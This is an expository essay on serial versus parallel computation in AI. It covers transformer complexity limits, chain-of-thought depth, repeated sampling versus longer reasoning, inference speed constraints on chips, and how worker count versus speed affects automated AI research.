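Li and colleagues used this idea to simulate any circuit. They ordered the gates so that each one comes after its inputs. For each token, the model uses attention to look up two earlier results, computes the next gate and writes its value. A transformer with a constant number of layers can therefore evaluate a circuit of T gates by writing about T tokens, however deep the circuit is.

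*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it generates.

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | at most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | tracking the swaps, or any other system with a fixed number of states |
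| Any polynomial number | exactly the problems in P |

A chain of only log2 n tokens adds little computing power because a circuit can check every possible chain in parallel. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are about a million chains of 20 tokens, and the circuit can pick the one in which every token follows from those before it. For a chain of 1,000 tokens, the circuit would have to check 2^1000 chains in parallel.

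Longer chains take more time to generate. If a problem needs n² tokens and the input has 1,000, the model has to write a million tokens, which takes almost three hours at 100 tokens per second. Merrill and Sabharwal think a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer is probably impractical. Their proof uses an idealised form of attention, and it only shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

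Li and colleagues tested whether transformers learn the five-object task in training. Without a chain of thought, small transformers mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions, but even models with few layers learned the task when they used one. To check whether the written steps helped only by giving a model more to learn from, Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the intermediate arrangements without reading them back. These models still failed, which suggests that the extra serial computation made the difference. This fits an earlier finding that models do no better when they write a row of dots before answering, which takes up time but carries no intermediate results.

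A chain of thought also avoids part of the parallelism tradeoff, because a transformer can train in parallel on steps that are already written, such as a textbook solution. It has to work serially only when it generates its own steps.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that progress on many important problems in machine learning requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They complain that researchers usually report computation as a single FLOP count, as if width and depth were interchangeable.

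They call a problem parallel if it is in NC and inherently serial otherwise. By this definition, tracking five objects is a parallel problem, even though a transformer probably can't do it in one pass for very long lists. They expect four kinds of problem to be inherently serial.

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton in which a row of cells changes step by step. Each cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. It has just eight rules, but predicting a cell's colour many steps ahead is P-complete.

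Billiard balls bouncing off walls and each other can act as logic gates, so predicting their positions can be as hard as running an arbitrary program. Liu and colleagues extend this to video, where a model that loses track of a hidden object has to replay all the collisions since the object was last visible.

**Sequential decisions.** They construct decision problems and prove that in these even an approximately optimal choice is inherently serial.

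**Mathematical questions.** The solution to a school problem is a network of arithmetic steps, much like a circuit, and evaluating arithmetic circuits is P-complete.

The mathematical example is the least convincing. The general case is hard because a long enough word problem can encode any circuit. But a typical school problem has only a few steps, and the theory doesn't apply to problems of a fixed small size.

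Liu and colleagues also proved a limit on diffusion models, which generate images or text by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, sometimes over hundreds of steps. If the network that removes the noise is in TC0, the whole model is limited to TC0 too, even if it runs infinitely many steps one after another.

The argument uses an earlier bound on the model's error. After T steps, the error compared with infinitely many steps is at most proportional to d/T, where d measures how complex the output is. For a yes-or-no answer, d stays the same however long the question is, so a fixed number of steps gets close enough to the result of infinitely many. Each step is a constant-depth pass, so the whole computation also has constant depth. This matches practice, where image quality stops improving after about 300 steps and one text model did about as well with 32 steps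 as with 1,024.

The theorem doesn't apply if the output becomes more complex as the problem grows, or if the network is badly trained or has a different training objective. The limit may therefore not apply to a diffusion model that writes a long solution in blocks, each based on the blocks before it.

Liu and colleagues recommend adding recurrent parts to today's mostly parallel models, though they admit that recurrence makes training harder. They want benchmarks to treat serial problems as a separate category, and suggest replacing some tasks with coarser versions that need fewer dependent steps. They also recommend processors with higher clock speeds and less data movement, such as wafer-sized chips. But clock speeds have risen slowly since 2004, and a wafer-sized chip mainly shortens the wait for data.

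### Theorems, assumptions and conjecture

The proofs that current models cannot solve all four kinds of problem in general depend on differences between complexity classes that nobody has proved, so Liu and colleagues go too far in calling the models "provably incapable" of it.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A transformer with limited precision stays within TC0 if it answers in one pass | proved |
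| With polynomially many written tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P | proved for idealised attention |
| No one-pass transformer can track five objects through lists of every length | follows if TC0 is smaller than NC1 |
| No one-pass transformer can evaluate every circuit | follows if TC0 is smaller than P |
| No polynomial number of processors can predict Rule 110 quickly | follows if NC is smaller than P |
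| Useful reasoning, planning and science need long serial chains | conjecture |

The conjecture in the last row matters far more to a forecaster than the unproved assumptions do, and better theorems about complexity classes wouldn't settle it. Most complexity theorists accept the assumptions, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0.

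### Rare worst cases, approximations and shortcuts

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a problem can be inherently serial in general even though a parallel method solves most cases that come up in practice. If the person reading out the swaps sometimes mentions where all the objects are, the listener can ignore everything before the last mention. The theorems cover the worst case, in which the person reading never mentions the objects' positions.

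An approximate answer may also be enough. An engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas without following the collisions of its molecules, although predicting the position of each molecule would take a very long chain of calculations. Liu and colleagues constructed decision problems for which approximation doesn't help, but nobody knows how common such problems are outside proofs.

Models can also learn shortcuts. Liu and colleagues think language models learn both fast rules of thumb and slower, more general methods, and fall back on the rules of thumb when they have too little computation per answer. They consider this a weakness because such rules often fail on unfamiliar problems. But a shortcut can also be reliable, as when someone who knows the multiplication table doesn't have to add up seven eights. Similarly, a network can reuse the results of many thousands of serial training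 steps in every later answer. For recognising a face, the hundred-step argument shows that a reliable shallow method exists.

For many tasks, slightly deeper models may be enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated how many layers a transformer needs if the length of the input has a limit. To track n swaps it needs at most

4 × log2 n + 5 layers,

with the logarithm rounded up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps and 80 layers for about 262,000. (Their introduction gives 107 and 440,000, apparently without the rounding.) So developers can probably solve the five-object problem for any list that matters in practice just by adding layers.

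They also studied whether a path connects two points in a network, which resembles the question that Minsky and Papert asked about perceptrons. Answering this takes 2 × log2 n + 18 layers for n points, so 32 layers could handle 128 points and 80 layers about 2 billion. But the method is as wasteful as the layered network for connected figures, because it needs n³ extra tokens as working space. That is about 2 million tokens for 128 points and 10^28 for 2 billion points, which is more than any computer could process.

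Extra layers help less with P-complete problems. Even if the number of layers grows as a power of log n, a transformer can't solve them unless NC equals P. So the 2025 result greatly weakens the TC0 limit as a prediction about real models, but it doesn't contradict the Serial Scaling Hypothesis.

### Tests of depth at equal compute

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers to track rearrangements of five objects and measured the longest list each could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Adding 4.8 layers doubled this length, close to the theoretical figure of four layers. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven rearrangements to it.

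According to their fitted curves, a network with 24 layers and a width of 512 can follow about 310 rearrangements, while one with 6 layers and a width of 1,024 can follow about 30. The two use nearly equal compute. They have about the same number of parameters, because the number per layer grows with the square of the width. If the trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of hundreds of trillions to follow 310 rearrangements. This is strong evidence that depth matters for this task, which was chosen because it needs depth.

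Liu and colleagues cite a similar result for robot control. In the hardest of three tasks, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096 units, although the wider network had over a hundred times as many weights. The TC0 theorems can't explain this, because both networks have constant depth. The deeper one may have been easier to train well.

Adding layers normally adds parameters. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, avoids this by running the same layers several times. *LoopCD* (2026) describes one called Huginn-0125, which stores eight layers and runs the middle four 32 times, for a total depth of 132 layers. Looping saves memory but doesn't reduce computation, since running a layer again takes as much computation as running a new one.

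Huginn and another looped model, Ouro, often match much larger ordinary models, but their training costs more for every loop. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) therefore compared looped and ordinary models with the same training compute. All the models in their main comparison were 20 layers deep, but some used the same block of layers two, four or eight times. The researchers trained 116 models and estimated the effective number of parameters as

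N_once + r^φ × N_rec,

where N_once is the number of parameters the model uses once, N_rec the number in the repeated block, and r the number of repetitions. If φ were 1, a repeated layer would be as good as a new one, and if φ were 0, repetition would add nothing. The measured value was 0.46. Running a block four times was therefore worth about 1.9 different blocks (4^0.46). A looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as an ordinary model with a billion.

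So repeated layers are a poor substitute for new ones for predicting text. The size of the gap depends on the design. Better connections between loops raised φ to 0.65, while a common way of reducing training compute lowered it to 0.38. Every model had the same depth, so the experiment measured how much worse reused layers are than new ones but could not measure the benefit of adding depth.

The effect on reasoning is less clear. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which looped models were worse than ordinary models at predicting text and recalling facts, but matched or beat them on reasoning tests. Their own models showed no consistent difference on mathematical word problems. They used at most about 4 × 10^20 FLOP per model, which may be too little for differences in reasoning to appear.

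Two smaller studies gave mixed results. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) compared models trained on little data. On a grammar test, a looped model scored 76.2, while an ordinary 48-layer model that needed the same compute to run scored 70.8. But the shallowest ordinary model scored 75.2, so most of the gap seems to come from the 48-layer model being too large for the data. In *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), a model that ran four layers six times scored 69.4 on the same kind of test, compared with 63.8 for an ordinary 12-layer model, but it used twice as much compute. With three loops, and so equal compute, it did about as well as the ordinary model. On another task, every looped model trained in the same way as the ordinary model scored less than half as high.

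"Equal compute" can refer to running a model or to training it. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters takes as much compute to run as an ordinary one with 3.9 billion, but 1.4 times as much to train. Comparing the two at equal running compute would therefore give the looped model more training compute.

These comparisons leave out the time a user waits. Each loop has to finish before the next can begin. For large clusters, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed 9 microseconds per multiplication and two multiplications per layer. At that rate, 132 layers take at least 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.14 milliseconds for eight layers. A wide, shallow model with the same number of operations per token could answer sooner if it had enough chips.

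## From 2024: longer reasoning against more attempts

Someone with extra compute for a problem can let a model write a longer chain of thought, which is serial, or use parallel sampling, which means running the model many times and choosing or combining the results. At 100 tokens per second, a hundred chains of 10,000 tokens take less than two minutes if there are enough chips to generate them all at once, while a single chain of a million tokens takes almost three hours. If the hundred short attempts solved the same problems as the long one, forecasters could treat extra parallel compute as equivalent to faster serial thinking.

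### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Let p be the chance that a single attempt is right. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of being right, the chance of getting at least one right answer in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 300 attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, 100 attempts have only a 0.01% chance of producing a right answer.

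Attempts by the same model may also go wrong in the same way. *UpSkill* (2026) suggests a rough correction. If the results of any two attempts have correlation ρ, then k attempts are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is Amdahl's formula with the correlation in place of the serial fraction. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred attempts are worth about nine, and no number of attempts is worth more than ten. In the example with p = 1%, the chance of success falls from 63% to about 9%.

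Uneven difficulty has a similar effect, even if the attempts at each problem are independent. Suppose p is 2% for half of the problems and zero for the other half. The average is still 1%, but a hundred attempts solve only 43% of the problems, and no number of attempts solves more than 50%. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns that pooling easy and hard problems can look like correlation between attempts. The cause matters little to a forecaster, because the simple formula is too optimistic either way. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that 1 − (1 − p)^k, calculated from the average success rate, is an upper bound.

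Strong models still almost never solve some problems (p near zero). In *Bank-World* (2026), four models each made eight attempts at 25 banking tasks, and each model had between five and eight tasks that it never fully completed. Eight failures don't prove that p is zero, since a task with p = 10% produces them 43% of the time, but they do suggest that further attempts would be a slow way to make progress. *CUA-SWE* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved 11 of 29 game programming tasks on the first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. If all the tasks had been equally hard, three attempts should have solved about 22.

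### Repeated sampling in 2024

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much parallel sampling could improve the results of then-current models. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system solved 43%.

Here too, the simple formula greatly overestimates the gain from more attempts. If every issue had a 15.9% chance of success per attempt, five attempts would have solved 58% of them. Five attempts solved about 30%, and it took 250 to reach 56%. Even so, five attempts with this cheap model cost less than $11 for the whole set and solved more issues than single attempts with GPT-4o, which solved 24% for $39, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 27% for $51.

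A correct attempt is only useful if someone can recognise it. Programmers can run tests and mathematicians can use a proof checker, although Brown and colleagues found that 11% of the SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution. They had no automatic checker for ordinary mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of these problems at least once in 100 attempts and 98.4% in 10,000. But when they picked the final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

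Voting fails here because a wrong answer can be more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 1% of the time and a particular wrong answer 20% of the time, more attempts make it more certain that the wrong answer wins. So the formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is right, and the chance of selecting a right answer can be less than half as high.

### The best mix by difficulty

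Snell, Lee and colleagues compared parallel attempts with serial revision on competition mathematics in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024). They trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to improve its earlier answers, because simply asking a model to correct itself rarely helped. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts.

With a budget of 128 answers per problem, the model did best on the easiest problems when it used the whole budget for serial revisions. On harder ones it did best with a mix, running several chains of revisions in parallel. Snell and colleagues attributed this to revision refining an answer that is already on the right track, while separate attempts can explore different approaches. By choosing the best mix for each level of difficulty, they matched or beat ordinary parallel sampling with as little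 as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 answers instead of 256. This comparison doesn't count the compute needed to estimate each problem's difficulty.

On the hardest problems, extra compute helped very little, and training a larger model worked better. Revision also turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, so the system needed a way to choose among the versions it had written.

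This result partly contradicts the intuition that hard problems need more serial thought, because pure revision helped most on problems the model could nearly solve anyway. But the experiment tested only an older model trained to revise short answers, and 128 successive revisions are not the same as one long, connected argument.

### Comparisons at equal compute

Later studies that gave both methods the same number of tokens reached opposite conclusions. *ParaThinker* (2025) found that a single chain stopped improving as its budget grew, while a majority vote over 64 chains reached much higher accuracy with the same total number of tokens. The 64 chains had up to 32,000 tokens each, or about two million in total. At 100 tokens per second per chain, they would take about five and a half minutes in parallel, while a single chain of the same total length would take almost six hours.

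*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) also favoured parallel sampling. It tested three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, that learned to reason from the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. With 16,000 tokens per mathematics problem, parallel chains were around 22% more accurate than a single chain that the researchers prolonged by telling the model to wait and think more.

*The Sequential Edge* (2025) found the reverse on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model Qwen3-30B scored 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points higher when it refined its answer in sequence than when its answer came from a vote over parallel attempts, at every budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.

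The advantage of serial reasoning was clearer in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which tested whether models could carry out many steps of a long task without losing track. At each step, one version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote a chain of thought, while another produced several immediate answers with the same total number of tokens and took a vote. Voting helped only slightly, far less than the chain of thought did. The theory of tracking swaps would suggest this result, since running more shallow computations in parallel doesn't make any of them deeper.

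These studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they test different kinds of longer reasoning. Telling a small model to keep going after it has finished is a poor test of serial thought. Voting across attempts works well if the model often finds the right answer and its mistakes are spread over many different wrong answers, but it can't supply an intermediate result that every attempt needs and none can compute. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several methods on eight open models, using more than 30 billion tokens, and found that no method was best in every case.

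In October 2026, Yang, Li and colleagues compared the two approaches in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, giving both the same maximum budget in dollars, four times that of a single answer. In the parallel version, the model wrote three answers and then chose one. In the serial version, it criticised its own answer and revised it if necessary. The table shows results for the two models that ran both versions, with the average cost per problem in brackets.

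| Model and task | One answer | Three answers, then a choice | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, mathematics | 76.7% ($0.051) | 86.7% ($0.176) | 80.0% ($0.096) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, mathematics | 51.7% ($0.048) | 50.0% ($0.156) | 50.0% ($0.059) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, programming | 99% ($0.013) | 96% ($0.077) | 98% ($0.017) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, programming | 76% ($0.019) | 75% ($0.080) | 76% ($0.025) |

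Only one of the four rows shows a sizeable gain, of six more problems out of 60. Revision also cost much less than its budget allowed, so the costs are not equal. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, solved 95% of the mathematics problems with a single answer at $0.103 each, a better result at a lower cost than the cheaper model achieved with additional attempts.

The programming results again depend heavily on how the final answer is chosen. Across five models, single answers were correct in 419 of 500 cases. When each model wrote three programs and picked one, the total fell to 376, partly because the model often failed to return a usable choice. With the same sets of programs, the total rose to 437 when Yang and colleagues kept the first available program in those cases, and picking the program that passed the most public examples gave 453.

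Parallel sampling also requires attempts that have no lasting effects. When an agent books a flight or deletes a file, its next attempt starts from different conditions. For such tasks, Yang and colleagues let the models compare several plans but carry out only one, and no model gained more than about two and a half points.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra serial steps can also reduce accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. The answer was always two, but the questions included irrelevant computer code or statements about probabilities. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable. On standard arithmetic tests without such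 distractions, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell much further, from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements. But this result came from ranking several answers to each question by length, and a model may write a long answer because it is already confused. When Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget themselves, the same drop didn't appear. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both kinds of test, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

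The same caution applies to *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025). When a model answered the same question several times, the shortest chain was up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest. This suggests that starting several attempts in parallel and keeping the first to finish is a way to use them that takes little compute, though it doesn't mean that cutting every chain short would help. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that each problem had a best range of chain lengths, beyond which accuracy was substantially lower.

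Each token in a chain of reasoning also takes more compute than the last, because of self-attention (*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, 2026). A model that reasoned for weeks would need a design in which compute per token stops rising.

### Systems that combine both

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a model at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. During training, its accuracy on programming problems rose in proportion to the logarithm of the length of its reasoning chains. But at about 100,000 tokens per answer, a single training step took about four hours on 256 A100 GPUs.

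They therefore split the reasoning into 16 parallel threads. In each thread, the model writes a solution, checks it several times and revises it if any check finds a fault, for up to 16 rounds. The system submits the solution that passed the most checks. On 456 hard competition problems, the submitted solution was right as often as at least one of 16 ordinary attempts by the underlying model was, and it beat GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting. The system used 7.6 million tokens per problem on average, several times as many as 16 ordinary attempts. Much of that compute went to recognising correct answers and repairing faulty ones, which the formula for k attempts does not count.

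Commercial systems also use parallel reasoning. *HeavySkill* (2026) gives Google's Gemini and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 as examples of "heavy thinking", a more flexible approach than running a fixed number of attempts and taking a vote. Unless the developer of such a system publishes the number of attempts, the length of each and how the final answer was chosen, outsiders can't tell whether a better score came from a better model or from running the old one more often.

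### Why thinking speed is not clock speed

All these methods have a minimum waiting time that depends on how fast a model writes one token after another. People sometimes estimate that speed by comparing a chip's clock, which ticks about a billion times per second, with neurons, which fire at most a hundred times per second. By that estimate, an AI would think ten million times faster than a person.

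Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* compares a chip's clock speed with the time its operations take. An A100 runs at up to 1.41 GHz, but fetching a number from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 clock cycles, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. A matrix multiplication takes at least about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles, and one large enough to use the chip's arithmetic units efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

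A model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer needs 200 multiplications in sequence for each token. At 100 microseconds each, they take 20 milliseconds, so the model writes 50 tokens per second. Erdil puts this at about 20 words per second, compared with perhaps one for a fast typist. If each multiplication took 4.5 microseconds, the limit would be about 1,100 tokens per second, but most of the chip's arithmetic units would be idle.

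An engineer who works on AI chips objected that this limit comes from sharing hardware. He thought a machine with a separate multiplier for each of the 175 billion connections in a GPT-3-sized model could run about a million times faster than a brain. He estimated that it would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100. Erdil replied that signals would take too long to cross so much silicon and that the layers would still have to run in order. The engineer answered that the machine could consist of many chips with optical links. But he conceded that slower machines with shared hardware earn more from the same silicon, which is a good reason to expect that nobody will build his version soon.

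### Why more chips serve more users

Arithmetic is often not what limits the speed of an existing chip. To write a token, the chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token on one chip, for short texts, as

max(pN/B, 2Nb/C),

where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, C the chip's FLOP/s and b the number of users it serves at once. The first term is the time for reading the parameters and the second is the time for arithmetic.

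Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, or 70 billion bytes at one byte each. An H100 has to read all of them to generate each token for a single user. It can read 3.3 trillion bytes per second, so each token takes 21 milliseconds and the user gets 47 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.07 milliseconds. The chip can use each parameter it reads for many users, so it could serve about 300 people in the same 21 milliseconds. That would raise its total output to about 14,000 tokens per second, but each person would still get 47. In practice the chip serves fewer users, because it also has to read stored data about each user's text.

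Several chips can share the reading, but then they have to combine their partial results about four times per layer. In Erdil's simplified model, with G chips, L layers and one microsecond for a message between neighbouring chips, the time per token is

pN/(GB) + 8L(√G − 1) microseconds.

Adding chips shrinks the first term but increases the second, because each exchange involves more chips. The table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, at two bytes per parameter.

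| H100s | Reading parameters | Exchanging results | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

The model runs five times faster on 26 chips than on 2, but adding more chips slows it down. Someone with 260 chips would do better to run ten copies of the model on 26 chips each, which would serve ten times as many users, or make ten times as many attempts at a problem, at the same speed. This estimate ignores several delays, so real speeds are lower. In 2024 the fastest provider using Nvidia chips served this model at about 150 tokens per second, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B at about 400.

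### Faster answers without more FLOP/s

Faster links would raise the maximum speed more than faster memory. In the same formula, increasing memory bandwidth tenfold raises the maximum speed by a factor of 2.6, while cutting message time to a tenth raises it by a factor of 4.3. A forecast that tracks only FLOP/s omits both memory bandwidth and message time.

Some companies design chips around these limits. Groq's chips keep the model's parameters in on-chip memory and can read about 150 trillion bytes per second, 45 times as many as an H100. But each chip stores very little data, so a large model has to be split across a great many chips, and sending messages between them again takes up part of the time saved.

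Software can also shorten the chain. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as a transformer processes a whole text at once in training. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that one. Erdil estimates that it accepts each drafted token with a probability of 70% to 90%. At 80%, a five-token draft advances the text by an average of about 3.4 tokens per pass, and even an endless draft would advance it by only five. The method preserves the large model's output quality exactly, and in his calculations it could about halve the time per token for Llama 3 70B.

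Larger models are slower. Adding layers lengthens the chain of sequential steps, and adding width means more parameters to read. Erdil derives a rule that the time per token grows roughly with the square root of the parameter count. Measurements of three sizes of Google's PaLM fit it well, with 4 milliseconds per token for 8 billion parameters, 13 for 62 billion and 32 for 540 billion. A forecaster who assumes that more compute will bring both larger models and faster thought is therefore counting some of that compute twice.

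### What this does to a forecast

Erdil also calculated the highest speed for Llama 3 70B on three generations of Nvidia chips, using a more detailed model without speculative decoding.

| Chip | Tokens per second | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 105 | 102 |
| A100 | 132 | 32 |
| H100 | 152 | 24 |

Nvidia introduced the V100 in 2017 and the H100 in 2022. In those five years, computing power that doubled every 18 months would have grown tenfold, while the top speed of this model grew by 45%. At that rate, speed doubles about every nine years. If a forecast has an AI thinking ten times faster after five years, hardware alone would take about 31 years to deliver that speedup. This extrapolation rests on two steps between chips and leaves out better software and smaller models of the same ability, which have probably contributed more. Even so, FLOP/s is a bad guide to the speed of a single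 chain of thought.

FLOP/s is a better guide to the number of attempts, since ten times the FLOP/s allows roughly ten times as many, provided that memory and networks keep up. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, going from 100 independent attempts to 1,000 raises the chance of at least one right answer from 63% to almost 100%. For the mixed set, where half of the problems are ones the model never solves, the same increase raises the chance from 43% to 50%.

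Buyers don't treat speed and parallel copies as equivalent either. To explain the speeds providers chose to offer, Erdil had to assume that the value of a token rises with about the cube of the speed at which it arrives. On that assumption, customers would pay about eight times as much per token for a model that generates tokens twice as fast. The exponent is a rough fit to a few companies' prices in 2024, but users would have no reason to pay extra for speed if they could replace it with more parallel copies.

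Even a model that wrote instantly would have to wait for its tools. *Second Thought* (2026) tested software agents that continue reasoning while their actions are running. This cut the median time per task only slightly, from 257 seconds to 229. Of the original 257 seconds, the model spent about 169 writing tokens and 72 waiting for tools. If writing had taken no time, the agent would have finished in about a third of the time.

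## 2025 and 2026: many AI workers against faster ones in research

Forecasts of AI now depend heavily on how much AI will speed up AI research. A laboratory whose AI researchers did ten years of work in one would reach later milestones sooner, even without better hardware. But a data centre can run many copies of an AI researcher much more easily than it can run a single fast one, because extra chips mostly allow more agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools) rather than faster ones.

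A forecaster has to decide how many ordinary workers can replace one fast worker. Moravec and Hanson argued about this for human researchers in 1998, and Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity" avoided the problem by assuming the researchers themselves would speed up.

### Faster thought and more thought

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treated the speed of minds and their number as separate quantities. A faster mind gains "serial causal depth", meaning that more of its thoughts can build on earlier ones in the same time, while a larger group has more thoughts in parallel. Yudkowsky thought human groups scale so badly that it needs explaining. His example was the chess match that Garry Kasparov won against "the World", a large crowd of players who voted on each move.

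In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter thought that teams of up to five people scale almost linearly, and that returns become terrible only with hundreds or thousands. Another pointed out that someone who joins a team of 5,000 chess players will mostly consider moves that others have already considered. But a third replied that computers are good at dividing up a search for chess moves, as Deep Blue had shown. The crowd may therefore have lost mainly because people coordinate poorly, rather than because chess is hard to divide.

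Bostrom made a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at tasks that split into parts. In the notes' example of looking up a fact on the internet, someone running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would be only a little faster than one.

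According to the notes, a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, since it can take the members' parts one after another. Groups benefit from different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could also vary its approach over time. Bostrom thought that either kind of superintelligence could eventually create the other. For example, a large group of slow AIs might design much faster chips, but a forecaster needs to know how long that would take.

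### Turning workers into progress

The simplest way to put this into a model is to raise the number of workers to a power:

research progress per year ∝ speed × (number of workers)^λ.

The exponent λ, usually between 0 and 1, sets the parallelism penalty, which is how much less progress results when the same labour comes from more workers instead of faster ones. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many workers make ten times as much progress, while workers a hundred times as fast make a hundred times as much if their experiments keep pace.

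| Exponent λ | Progress with 100 times the workers | Workers needed for 10 times the progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.4 | 6.3 times | 316 times |
| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 10,000 times |

The proviso about experiments matters a lot. If researchers now spend 10% of their time waiting for experiments, and the experiments always take as long as they do now, thinking a hundred times faster makes the researchers only 9.2 times as productive, by Amdahl's law. That is slightly worse than hiring a hundred times as many researchers at λ = 0.5.

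The extra researchers need a hundred times as much compute to run the same number of experiments each. They need to run many experiments at once, whereas fast workers need each experiment to finish quickly. A data centre is better at running many at once, unless the agents are already using most of its chips.

The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* listed compute for large experiments and the time experiments take to run among the likely bottlenecks. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might change the world.) The researchers weren't sure how far several small experiments could replace one large one, because some new algorithms work at a large scale but not at a small one. But they expected AI to get more out of the same compute by designing experiments better and eliminating subtle bugs.

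Nobody has a good measurement of λ for AI research. In a LessWrong discussion about an imaginary company with automated researchers, one participant used 0.4 because it was around the harshest penalty he had heard of. At that value, having 50 times as many workers would speed up research about as much as having workers five times as fast. A critic warned that a thousand research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times.

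Another participant suggested modelling research as a tree of results, each depending on earlier ones, because people were mostly arguing from intuition about whether that tree is deep and narrow or wide. If someone could estimate the total work in a research programme and its longest chain of dependent results, which correspond to the work and depth of a computation, Brent's bounds would give the largest possible speedup from adding workers.

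### Why the history of science leaves the penalty open

History is the obvious source of evidence on λ, since the number of scientists has grown enormously. A commenter on Bostrom's chapter had counted the significant advances on four lists and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the organisation of science, arguing that scientists can't absorb or even notice most of what others produce.

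Other commenters thought earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, but a few years later a publishable result required stacking clean sheets of different materials, wiring them up and destroying the surface they had been built on. The organisational theory also seems to imply that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, and he doubted that it would.

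Economists' models show why this argument is so hard to settle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, uses the formula

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β),

where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The paper takes the growth in researchers as 4% per year and the growth in technology as 1.25%. For technology to grow at a steady rate, the two effects must cancel out, so 4λ = 1.25β, or β = 3.2λ.

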